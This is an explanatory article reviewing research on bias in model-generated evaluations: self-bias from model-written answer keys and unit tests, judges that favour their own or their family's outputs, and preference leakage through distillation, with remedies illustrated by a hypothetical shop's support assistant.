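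To separate writing the test from judging it, the researchers scored the translations in two ways. In one, an independent translation metric graded them, so a model could gain only from having written the texts. In the other, the model that wrote the texts also graded the translations, which adds any preference it has for its own output. Each set of grades ranked the three models from 1 to 3. The measure of bias is a model's average rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other two models' tests, so a negative number means that the model ranks itself too favourably. The table shows averages over translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo:

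| Model | Wrote the test | Wrote the test and judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.124 | −0.261 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.239 | −0.294 |
| Claude Opus 4 | −0.093 | −0.550 |

All three models were significantly more biased when they both wrote the test and judged the translations. Most of GPT-4.1's bias was already present when it only wrote the test, while most of Claude's came from judging. When each model did both, it ranked its own translations first, so a developer who used one of them to choose a translation model would have chosen that same model.

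Part of the advantage came from writing each text and its reference translation together. The metric's average error score for translations of Gemini's Bemba texts was 8.49 when Gemini wrote only the texts, and 2.73 when it also wrote the translations. Gemini apparently wrote texts that were easier to translate when it had to translate them itself. The effect was much smaller for the other two models. Bias remained when the models wrote only the texts, and Xu and colleagues attribute this to repetition. Each model's texts were more similar to one another than to the other models' texts, even when the topics differed. In 22.3% of Gemini's texts, sequences of four words recurred at least ten times. Models translated their own repetitive texts better than the other models did.

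These are languages in which the models write poorly, and the bias largely disappeared when they wrote in English. For translation from English into Bemba and Aymara, it ranged from −0.15 to 0.14, with no consistent direction. The researchers also had the models write and judge general chat prompts:

| Language of the prompts | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −0.018 | −0.205 | 0.005 |
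| Korean | 0.068 | −0.208 | −0.038 |
| Bemba | −0.385 | −0.218 | −0.180 |

Gemini and Claude showed almost no bias in English or Korean. GPT-4.1 favoured itself in those languages about as much as it did in Bemba, so a lack of fluency can't explain its result. None of these nine figures is marked as statistically significant in the paper.

There is also no independent measure of which model was better. The researchers used the other two models' rankings as a stand-in for the truth, but those models may favour themselves too. If GPT-4.1's own test moves it up to first place, Gemini or Claude moves down, and that model's ranking of itself then looks more inflated than it is. The measure can therefore show that each model ranks itself higher than the others rank it, but not how far each ranking is from the truth.

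The bias also matters less when one system is clearly better. All three models ranked Gemma 3, Mistral Large and Qwen3 in the same order for translation from Bemba. A team comparing a strong model with a much weaker one will probably choose correctly whichever model writes the test.

The two papers suggest that wrong answer keys are the main danger for a developer working in English. Yuan and colleagues found a clear advantage in English tests with keys, and most of it came from the keys. Xu and colleagues used no keys and found little bias in English for two of their three models.

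### Tests for model-written code

Coding agents often write both a program and its tests. A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. The input is like a test question and the expected result is like its answer key, so research on unit tests can help us examine the two separately.

*Coding Triangle* (2025) ran models' programs on two kinds of test. When a model wrote both the inputs and the expected results, its programs' pass rate was up to 40% higher than on the real tests. When the model wrote only the inputs and a correct solution supplied the results, the pass rate was at most 5% higher. The second kind of test also used random inputs, so the source of the results was not the only difference, but the pattern matches the one in mathematics. Some programs that failed all of a problem's real tests still passed every test their own model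 had written.

Models also write worse tests after they have seen a faulty program. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs from five models, leaving out those with obvious faults. They then had each model write tests, either in the conversation that contained its faulty program or in a new one that contained only the task description. Tests written in the original conversation caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for those written in a new one. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not help when the model could see the code. Tests based on the description alone often triggered fewer faults but caught more, so the weakness of the other tests probably lies in their expected results rather than their inputs.

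The same model wrote the tests in both cases, so this experiment measures the harm of seeing a wrong answer, not the harm of being related to the model that gave it. The shop can avoid the harm of seeing a wrong answer by never showing the assistant's reply to the model that drafts the key. It should lose little by doing this, because in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), tests based on a specification did about as well as tests based on the code when the code was correct.

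A false statement in the question can also mislead both the answers and the tests. *Verification Trap* (2026) put false premises into programming tasks and had models write tests to pick the best of up to 64 candidate programs. The tests tended to rest on the same premise, and the final choice was correct 13.81 percentage points less often. In a third of the cells in the shop's grid, the customer believes a wrong rule, so a model that drafts keys from the messages alone could easily adopt the customer's version.

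It is less clear whether a model's tests omit the same inputs that its code fails to handle. In *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), four models repaired programs after software upgrades and wrote test inputs for the repairs. The old program supplied the expected results, so only the choice of inputs could go wrong. Qwen3-8B's tests let through 33.0% of its own wrong repairs, and gpt-oss-20b's let through 33.9% of its own. Tests from the stronger GPT-5.6-luna let through 17.0% and 8.3%, respectively.

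Model strength alone could explain that difference, since the weaker models produced no valid test for many tasks. On the 21 tasks where all four models wrote valid tests, models' own tests let through 16.1% of wrong repairs on average, and tests from other models let through 18.7%. Chen and colleagues suggest that a strong test writer matters more than an independent one. However, the comparison depends heavily on GPT-5.6-luna. Among the other three models, the averages are 21.5% for their own tests and 15.6% for one another's. There are too few models and tasks to settle the question.

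Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, also found that a fresh conversation helped more than a different vendor's model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services and wrote tests for them, and the researchers counted how many of 46 planted faults the tests detected. The builder's own tests detected 85.1%. Tests written by the same model in a fresh conversation detected 95.4%, and tests written by GPT-5.5, also in a fresh conversation, detected 85.1%.

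The fresh verifier had an advantage over the builder because it also got a list of small changes to the program that its first tests had missed. All 15 finished programs were correct, so the tests had no shared mistake to repeat. The builder had left some behaviour untested. GPT-5.5 may have done worse because it was weaker at this task, so its result doesn't show whether it shared fewer mistakes with the builder.

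Such gaps are common in current agents. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 280 series of 20 programming requests. The agents submitted their work once it passed their own tests, but it passed hidden tests from the projects' human developers for only 66% to 84% of the requests. The agents' own tests barely lowered the chance of submitting a mistake.

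Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, analysed 14,320 tests from four models and found that they concentrated on normal inputs and neglected exceptional ones, as human-written tests also do. Tests written by a related model may even be better at catching some bugs. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports that model-written tests missed bugs in human code much more often than bugs in model-written code, presumably because they target the mistakes that models tend to make.

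### More varied questions and different wording

Xu and colleagues tried to reduce the bias by keeping only the 50 of each model's 200 texts that least resembled the rest. With these instead of 50 random texts, the bias from test-writing went from −0.207 to −0.170 for Gemini, from −0.240 to −0.195 for GPT-4.1 and from −0.053 to 0.045 for Claude. That is a modest gain for discarding three quarters of the texts. It would probably help the shop even less, because its questions are in English and the models' English texts were already varied, though the shop has other reasons to remove duplicates.

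Yuan and colleagues tested several other remedies, separately and then together. The table shows the average self-bias, now with a third test of common sense. The starting values differ from the earlier ones because the researchers averaged over many random selections of models.

| Change to the generated tests | Mathematics | Language understanding | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.121 | 0.080 | 0.110 |
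| Models pool their lists of subjects | 0.118 | 0.075 | 0.106 |
| Models reword one another's questions | 0.107 | 0.076 | 0.111 |
| Models revise keys after seeing others' answers | 0.111 | 0.058 | 0.102 |
| All three | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.093 |
| All three, with the tests mixed | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| All three, with the tests mixed and weighted | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Rewording the questions helped somewhat in mathematics and hardly at all elsewhere. Xu and colleagues warn that a model that rewords questions may also add its own patterns to them. If the shop wants to try rewording, it should use a model unrelated to either candidate and check that each reworded message still has the same dates.

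### Keys checked by several models

Wrong answer keys caused most of the self-bias, but revising the keys removed only 8% of it in mathematics. The model that wrote a key saw the other models' answers and reasoning but still made the final decision itself. o3-mini judged 87.7% of the keys correct before revision and 89.2% after. Gemini 2.0 Flash's keys became slightly less accurate.

The shop can make better use of a second model by having a person check each key that differs from the model's answer. In the example with ten wrong keys, the unrelated system's answers differ from 26 keys, 8 of which are wrong, so a person who checks those 26 will find most of the errors. The related system's answers differ from 22 keys, but only 4 of those are wrong, so nearly the same amount of work finds half as many errors.

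### Tests from several generators

Mixing questions from several models reduced self-bias far more than the other remedies in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, largely because each model has an advantage only on the questions it wrote. If five models contribute equally, that is a fifth of the test. With equal shares, self-bias fell from 0.031 with three generators to 0.008 with seven.

The full method also gives more weight to tests whose results agree with those of the combined test. With three generators, this weighting made almost no difference. It could do harm if most generators shared a mistake, because it would then give the least weight to the test that was right. Mixing doesn't correct shared mistakes either. If every generator counts the return period from delivery, the combined test will too.

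Across the three subjects and two ways of generating questions, using mixed tests also raised the average correlation between models' scores on the generated and human-written tests from 0.655 to 0.833, and used about 30% more tokens. The higher correlation makes the tests more useful for comparing models but, as with other generated tests, doesn't mean that a pass rate is accurate.

A shop with only two candidates can have each of them write half the questions and report the results separately. In an invented example:

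| | Model A's score | Model B's score | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from A | 88% | 82% | +6 |
| Questions from B | 80% | 84% | −4 |
| Both halves | 84% | 83% | +1 |

Each model scores higher than the other on the questions it wrote. If writing the questions helps both models equally, the advantage is 5 points and A's real lead is 1 point. A shop that had used only A's questions would have seen a lead of 6. The advantages may not be equal, though, so the shop shouldn't choose A because of that one point. Questions from a third, unrelated model or from customers would be a better way to decide.

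### Keys written by people

If a person corrects all ten wrong keys in the earlier example, both systems score 76, even if one is closely related to the model that wrote the test. None of the automatic remedies can guarantee this. The person has to work from the policy rather than the model's draft or the assistant's reply, and the policy has to be clear. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) likewise found that writing a correct specification still requires a human.

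For 123 short questions about returns, someone who knows the policy can check every key. That isn't practical for thousands of questions, or for questions that take an expert a long time to check. A developer can then start with the keys that differ from an unrelated model's answers, but she should also check a random sample of the rest. In the example, the review of the 26 disagreements misses two wrong keys because the unrelated model gives the same wrong answers. Someone has to compare those keys with the policy to find the errors.

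## Judges that favour their own model family

A shop with sound questions and correct answer keys still needs a model judge for some criteria, and that judge may favour models from its own family. Suppose a GPT model compares two versions of the shop's assistant, one built on GPT and the other on Claude, and prefers the GPT version's reply in 60 of 100 cases. The judge may be biased towards its own family, or the GPT version may be better. Either could produce the same votes, so researchers who want to measure the bias need evidence of quality that doesn't come from the judge.

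### Recognition and familiarity

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested three models on summaries of news articles to find out whether a model prefers a text because it wrote it. With a simple prompt and no fine-tuning, all three could tell their own summaries from those written by people or other models more than half the time. Fine-tuning made them almost perfect at it. When the researchers fine-tuned models to recognise their own text better or worse, self-preference rose and fell roughly linearly with recognition. They also fine-tuned models on other properties that might have explained the link.

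In the same year, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri offered familiarity as an explanation. A judge may reward text that it finds predictable, and its own text happens to be predictable to it. The usual measure is perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to each next word, and for a text of N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model's perplexity on a text is 2 if it gives every word a probability of one half, and 10 if it gives every word a probability of one in ten. A model mostly writes words to which it assigns a high probability, so its own replies have low perplexity for it, and probably for other models in its family. If familiarity were the whole explanation for a judge's favouritism, the judge would favour an unrelated model's reply just as much when its perplexity was equally low.

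### Questions with known answers

The most direct way to separate quality from bias is to use questions with a known answer. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compare their own answers with those of seven other models. The questions covered mathematics, factual knowledge and programming, and each judge saw every pair in both orders.

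Stronger models chose their own answers more often, and usually correctly. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a maths question that only one of the two models had answered correctly, it was right 96.6% of the time. Models that solved more problems were also better judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 across the three kinds of task.

When its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own in 86% of cases in mathematics and 73% in factual knowledge. Strong models make fewer mistakes, but they were more likely than weak ones to prefer their own answer when it was wrong. Judges made this error less often when they reasoned step by step before the verdict.

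These percentages can't show that authorship matters. A judge that counts the days from delivery will probably approve a refund for the coat whether GPT or Claude wrote the promise.

### Human ratings and a regression

In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) measured quality with human ratings because many replies have no single right answer. They objected that Panickssery and colleagues had compared a judge's scores for its own text with its scores for other text, which counts any real difference in quality as bias. Comparing a judge's scores directly with people's has a different problem, because some judges score every model more generously than people do.

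Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families each answered 596 prompts and then rated the answers. Three trained people also rated every answer on the same criteria, such as completeness, helpfulness and correctness. The researchers then fitted a regression, which in simplified form is

judge's score = a + b × human score + γ (if the judge wrote the answer) + λ (if a relative wrote it)

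The values of a and b can differ from judge to judge, which allows for general leniency and for judges that respond only weakly to quality. Self-preference is γ and family preference is λ. In the researchers' illustration, b is 0.8, γ is 0.25, and people rate two answers 0.5 each. The judge gives its own answer 0.65 and the other model's answer 0.40.

The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B rated its own answers too low. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, whereas Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, at around 0.02 when most average scores lay between 0.9 and 1. But they were about as large as the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so they could change which of the two ranked first.

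For the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, self-preference was higher on correctness than on most other criteria, which shared errors could explain.

The human ratings were an unreliable measure of quality. Agreement between raters averaged only 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, partly because they gave most answers similar high marks. Noisy ratings can cause the regression to attribute some of a good model's advantage to self-preference. But the main pattern remained when Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human ratings with ratings from other models, adjusted for length, or dropped the weakest models.

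The regression also counts a judge's other preferences as self-preference if people don't share them. For example, a judge may score a certain layout higher and also use it in its own replies. This makes it harder to tell why the judge favours its own replies, but the shop's score would be too high in either case.

### Replacing the judge's own wrong answer

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a test for the objection that a confused judge might accept anyone's mistake. It works as follows:

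1. Choose a question on which the judge's own answer is wrong, or worse than a reference model's.
2. Ask the judge to compare the two answers, and record the probability that it votes for its own.
3. Replace the judge's answer with another model's answer to the same question, one that also loses to the reference, and ask again.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first.

What remains is the extra support that the judge gives to its own bad answer. If there are several replacement answers, the researchers average over them. They applied the test to four earlier studies, including those of Panickssery and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, with 16 models and nine datasets. These are some of the results:

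| Judge and task | Votes for its own bad answer | Votes for another model's bad answer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, factual knowledge | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, translation | 31.0% | 27.9% | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

According to the body of the paper, 89.6% of the self-preference measured earlier disappears under the test and 10.4% remains. The abstract can be read as saying that 89.6% remains, but the detailed results support the body. Across 54 combinations of judge and dataset, the unweighted average reduction is 93%. A statistically significant preference remains in 28 of the 54 (52%), and in 21 others the difference is zero or negative.

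A significant preference remained for all three judges tested on translation and on truthfulness, and for 7 of the 11 tested on factual knowledge, but for only 2 of the 11 tested on mathematics. It disappeared on news summaries, the task that Panickssery and colleagues had used. Where a significant preference remained, it averaged about 10 percentage points.

The evidence from the summaries is weaker than it looks. The replacements for GPT-4's summaries came from models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. These could have been better than GPT-4's even though they lost to the reference, and a fair judge would then vote for them more often. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't rule out such differences, especially on subjective tasks. Across all tasks, though, the judges and their replacements had similar overall success rates.

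The test also casts doubt on step-by-step reasoning as a remedy, though the results are mixed. With reasoning, the difference for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics rose from 9.4 to 18.9 points, but other judges improved. The gains that Chen and colleagues saw may have come partly from judges getting better at spotting wrong answers in general.

The shop can't conclude that 90% of its problem has gone. Llama 3.3 70B voted for other models' wrong answers 42.1% of the time, which isn't self-preference but would still ruin a test. The subtraction also cancels out errors that the assistant's model and the replacement share. If both wrongly count from delivery and the judge accepts both replies, the difference is zero, but the shop still has a wrong reply marked as a pass.

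In a further check, the researchers used only replacements that gave the same wrong final answer as the judge. Three of the 11 judges still preferred their own version, by 8 to 13 points on average across mathematics, factual knowledge and programming. Something in the reasoning or wording, beyond the answer itself, seems to have influenced those judges.

### False pass rates under a rubric

All the judges in that study chose between two answers. A shop that wants a pass rate is more likely to have its judge check one reply at a time against yes-or-no criteria. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether this removes the bias. Twelve models from the GPT, Claude, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families produced outputs and judged them. The researchers compared false pass rates:

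ratio = false pass rate on the judge's own outputs ÷ average false pass rate on unrelated models' outputs

A ratio of 1 means the judge is equally lenient to both. The researchers left other models in the judge's family out of the denominator and calculated a separate ratio for them.

The researchers used three benchmarks. IFEval contains instructions that code can check, such as avoiding commas. LiveCodeBench contains programming problems. The judge had to say whether a program would pass a particular test, and they could check its answer by running the program. HealthBench contains physician-written criteria for medical conversations. The table shows both false pass rates for the programming tests, followed by the ratios for all three benchmarks.

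| Judge | Own failures passed | Others' failures passed | Programming ratio | IFEval ratio | HealthBench ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 4B | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.21 | 1.06 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | 1.12 | 0.71 |
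| Gemma 3 12B | 59.7% | 61.5% | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 | 1.30 | 1.12 |

So judges could be biased even when a criterion had an objectively right verdict. The evidence is much stronger for programming than for IFEval, where 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1 but few of the differences were statistically significant. GPT-5's IFEval ratio of 1.47 is based on only 32 of its own failures and has a 95% interval of 0.48 to 2.53.

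GPT-5's programming ratio of 20 is so large mainly because it rarely passed unrelated models' failures. It passed 128 (38%) of its own 337 failures, but on average only 1.9% of an unrelated model's. If it had passed 10% of those, its ratio would have been 3.8, even with the same leniency to itself.

The ratio also says little about how far a score rises. If a judge passes every good output, its false passes add

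share of bad outputs × false pass rate

to the score. GPT-5's programs failed about 6% of the tests, so passing 38% of these failures adds roughly 2 percentage points. Llama 4 Maverick has a ratio of only 1.34, but its programs failed about 36% of the tests and it passed 77.8% of the failures, which adds about 28 points. A team that used Llama 4 Maverick to test its own code would get a badly inflated score from a judge with only a moderate preference for itself.

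#### Harder mistakes

A strong model's mistakes may be harder for any judge to detect, and the few test failures in GPT-5's programs might have been subtle. To account for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately all 12 judges assessed them, and recalculated the ratios within each group. GPT-5's ratio was 13.7 for programs on which the judges were right 50% to 60% of the time, 14.7 in the next group and 7.4 in the one after. Difficulty therefore explains part of the ratio of 20, but far from all of it.

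The same control gives a less certain result for GPT-oss-120B. Its ratio fell from 5.97 to 1.13 for programs that the judges assessed correctly 50% to 60% of the time, and the interval for that group includes 1. The ratio was 2.0 and 4.0 in the next two groups. Many of these groups contain few failures, so their ratios are imprecise.

#### Relatives

GPT-5 was also lenient toward GPT-oss-120B's programs, with a ratio of 11.9 compared with unrelated models. GPT-oss-120B had a ratio of 9.0 for GPT-5's programs and 6.0 for its own. The two Claude judges had family ratios of 1.6 and 1.7 on programming. On IFEval, most family ratios were close to 1.

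A team that replaces its judge with another size from the same family may therefore gain nothing. GPT-oss-120B would be particularly tempting for checking GPT-5's code, since developers can run it themselves, but here it judged GPT-5's code more leniently than its own.

#### GPT-5's bonus on HealthBench

The medical criteria in this experiment have no objectively right verdicts, so the researchers used a majority vote among five judges, one from each family, as the reference. For each judge, they calculated how far its scores for each model differed from the reference, then subtracted the judge's average difference to remove general leniency.

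By this measure, GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale, and Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by 10.9. Llama 4 Maverick showed no clear bias towards itself, and Gemma 3 12B underrated itself by 2.1 points. Other judges' ratings of GPT-5 also varied. Gemma 3 27B underrated it by 7.5 points, so replacing GPT-5 with Gemma 3 27B as the judge would lower GPT-5's relative standing by about 12 points.

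Some of GPT-5's bonus may be deserved. It had the highest reference score of the 12 models, and it might have detected merits that the majority missed. Its ratio fell from 1.54 to 1.38 when the researchers compared it only with models of similar quality. But the reference included a judge from GPT-5's family, which could hide some of the bias. When they removed that judge, the ratio rose to 1.67.

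#### Which criteria raise the bias

Pombal and colleagues then used a regression on about 212,000 HealthBench verdicts to find which criteria made judges especially lenient to themselves. They express each feature's effect on self-preference as an odds ratio, where 1 means no effect.

| Feature of the criterion | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| About communication | 6.5 |
| About emergency referrals | 2.2 |
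| About global health | 2.1 |
| About complex responses | 1.5 |
| Describes a fault | 1.08 |
| Longer wording | 0.98 |

The figure for communication is very uncertain, with an interval from about 1.1 to 38. Longer wording had no clear effect. Criteria that describe a fault, which a good output should not meet, raised self-preference very slightly.

That matters for the shop's judge prompt, which describes a fault by asking whether the reply states a refund condition that the policy doesn't contain. If the judge would otherwise pass 20% of bad replies, an odds ratio of 1.08 would raise this to only about 21%, so there is little reason to reword the question. A criterion such as "explains the decision kindly" is more suspect. On IFEval, self-preference also fell when the researchers removed criteria on which judges often disagreed, which suggests that disagreement can help identify criteria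 worth rewriting.

#### Rubrics and pairwise choices

Pombal and colleagues also tested other judging formats on IFEval outputs, with the open models as judges. Self-preference was clearly stronger when a judge chose between two outputs than when it checked a rubric. They suggest that a judge can identify its own output more easily when it sees both side by side. Asking for a single score produced about as much bias as the rubric did. Checking one criterion at a time produced slightly more bias than checking all of them together.

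That small difference is no reason for the shop to combine its criteria. But the shop has more reason to worry about the judge's model family if it uses pairwise choices to compare a GPT version of its assistant with a Claude version.

#### Recognition and familiarity again

The same experiments provide a newer test of the two explanations from 2024. Nine open models classified each output as their own or not. On programming, their combined ratio was 1.88 for their own programs that they recognised and 0.72 for those they didn't. The difference was smaller on HealthBench (1.01 and 0.78) and IFEval (1.16 and 1.09).

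This fits the recognition explanation but doesn't prove it. When a program looks correct to a model, the model may be more likely both to label the program as its own and to pass it.

Familiarity explained the bias less well. Among the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity, where the judge's own text and other models' text were similarly predictable, the ratio was still 1.48 on programming, compared with 1.03 on HealthBench and 0.94 on IFEval. The models' own outputs rarely had high perplexity, so we can learn little from the other quarters. Length was also associated with the bias. On programming, the ratio for all 12 judges was 0.90 for their shortest outputs and 5.32 for their longest, perhaps because mistakes in long programs are harder to find.

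### Comparing the two sets of results

One study's correction removes about 90% of the self-preference measured earlier, while the other study finds a judge that passes its own failures 20 times as often as other models' failures. Much of the apparent conflict comes from calculating the two figures differently. The 90% is the share of a raw voting rate that disappears after a subtraction, and the 20 is a ratio.

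Dividing the voting rates in the first study gives ratios that can be compared with those of Pombal and colleagues, though only roughly, because a vote between two answers isn't the same as a pass. For Qwen2.5-72B's votes for bad answers in mathematics, the ratio is 54.1 ÷ 34.1, or 1.6. Llama 3.3 70B also has a ratio of 1.6 on factual knowledge, and Llama 3.1 8B has 0.9 in mathematics. These ratios are in the range that Pombal and colleagues found for most judges. GPT-5 on programming is the exception.

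Roytburg and colleagues have the stricter control because they always compare two bad answers to the same question. They test only pairwise choices, and their judges are mostly open models from 2024, along with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Pombal and colleagues test newer judges in a format closer to what the shop would use, and they use code to establish the ground truth on two of their three benchmarks. But their main ratio compares failures on different tests, so difficulty is a serious concern.

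One of their comparisons comes close to the stricter control. On 209 programming tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, GPT-5, as a judge, wrongly passed its own programs 5.5 times as often as Claude's (interval 3.1 to 12.8). The two programs may have failed the same test in different ways, one more obvious than the other, but the difficulty of the questions can't easily explain a gap this large.

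In both studies, a real preference for their own output remains in some judges on some tasks, but neither study shows that every model favours itself. Nor does either separate a preference for the model's own text from a shared mistake about which answer is right. GPT-5 may pass its faulty program because it recognises the style, or because it repeats the same faulty reasoning when it reads the code. The shop would need a different remedy for each, since hiding the author's style would not correct the reasoning.

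### Pairs of equal quality

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of equally good answers. Twenty models answered 100 general prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which weren't among the 20, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were no more than 0.25 apart.

Each model then chose between its own answer and an equal one from another model, twice, with the order swapped. The researchers counted the choice only if the model picked its own answer both times. As a baseline, they had it choose between equal answers from two other models, with one of the two designated as the target, and counted how often it picked the target both times. Self-preference is the first rate minus the second:

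| Judge | Picks its own answer | Picks the target | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | 0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | 0.226 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.395 | 0.371 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.007 | 0.007 | −0.001 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 |

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed almost no bias either way. The bias can differ a lot between versions from one developer, as it did for the two DeepSeek models. It can also differ between tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred other models' answers here but was too lenient towards its own programs in the rubric experiment, so a developer can't assume a judge's bias on one task carries over to another.

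A result near zero can mean that a judge is inconsistent rather than fair. Llama 3.2 3B almost never picked the same answer after the order changed, whoever had written it, so it showed no consistent preference.

The baseline corrects for this inconsistency, but it can't remove a preference for a particular style. As the researchers define it, each pair of other models' answers can enter the baseline with either answer as the target, so the baseline is about half the share of consistent verdicts, whatever the judge prefers. If a judge prefers bullet points and also writes in them, that still counts as self-preference.

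The paired answers may also differ slightly in quality. The two scoring models differed from each other by 0.54 points on average, about twice the margin for calling two answers equal. When Yang and colleagues had three experts sort difficult cases into groups of equal quality, the experts and the automatic method agreed on 79.8% of pairs. Some of the apparent bias could therefore be the judges' reasonable disagreement with GPT-5 and Gemini about which answer was better.

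The researchers also tried having judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking the majority verdict. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. It might help the shop choose between two prompts, but, like other narrow criteria, it doesn't protect against a judge that misreads the policy.

### Measuring the shop's own judge

Developers have released newer models since these studies, and their results vary too much between models and tasks for the shop to look up a correction. The shop can measure its own ratio, but it needs replies that a person has confirmed are wrong, some from its assistant and some from a version built on an unrelated model, preferably to the same questions.

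Suppose the shop collects 30 wrong replies from each version, and its judge passes 12 from the related version and 6 from the unrelated one. The false pass rates are 40% and 20%, a ratio of 2. With so few replies, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six, so the shop would need more wrong replies before attributing the gap to family preference.

The gap matters if the shop is choosing between the two versions, because the judge may wrongly pass more of the related version's replies. If the shop only wants to know whether its current assistant is ready to launch, it should look at the 40%. A judge could have a ratio of 1 and still pass 40% of each version's wrong replies.

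## Systems trained on outputs from the judge's family

If the shop's assistant runs on GPT, a GPT judge is obviously related to it. The relation is harder to notice when the shop trains its own model. Suppose the shop wants cheaper replies, so it has GPT answer several thousand customer messages, fine-tunes the small open model Mistral 7B on the answers, and uses GPT to grade the result. Although Mistral 7B comes from a different company, GPT is now grading a model trained on GPT's answers.

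Training a student model on a teacher model's outputs is called distillation. It can lead to a bias that Li and colleagues call preference leakage, in which a judge related to the teacher scores the student too highly because the student has picked up the teacher's habits. Unlike in ordinary self-preference, the judge grades another model's text.

### The experiment and its score

Li and colleagues had three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, answer 30,000 prompts from a public collection. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each teacher's answers, which produced six student models. They used the base versions of Mistral and Qwen because the chat versions might already have been trained on outputs from another company's model. The teachers then judged pairs of students built on the same base model, comparing their answers to two sets of general questions,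 Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions).

The preference leakage score compares a student's win rate under its own teacher with its win rate under its rival's teacher. Each student contributes one term:

term = (win rate with its own teacher as judge − average of the two win rates) ÷ average of the two win rates

If a student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher is the judge and 40% when the other teacher is, its average is 50%. The 60% is 10 points above that average, so the student's term is 10 ÷ 50, or 20%. The pair's score is the mean of both students' terms. If there are no ties, the other student also wins 60% with its own teacher as judge and 40% with the other, so the pair's score is 20%.

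The two judges are 20 points apart. If they favor their own students equally, each gives its own student 10 points, not 20, more than a neutral judge would. The score can't show whether the bias is equal.

On AlpacaEval, each judge preferred the Mistral model trained on its own outputs. The model trained on GPT-4o's answers beat the one trained on Gemini's in 55.1% of comparisons when GPT-4o judged, but in only 36.8% when Gemini judged. This gives a preference leakage score of 18.4%.

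### Results for different pairs of teachers

Li and colleagues later added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a fourth judge. The table shows scores averaged over the two sets of questions:

| Pair of judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
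| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost no leakage, so training on a judge's answers doesn't always produce it. But a score near zero only means that the two judges gave similar win rates, which would also happen if both were biased towards the same student by the same amount.

The main experiment has no human labels to show which judge was biased. In a separate check, three annotators compared answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Judged against their choices, Gemini favoured its students most and Llama least. Li and colleagues suggest that a teacher with a more distinctive style gives its students more to copy.

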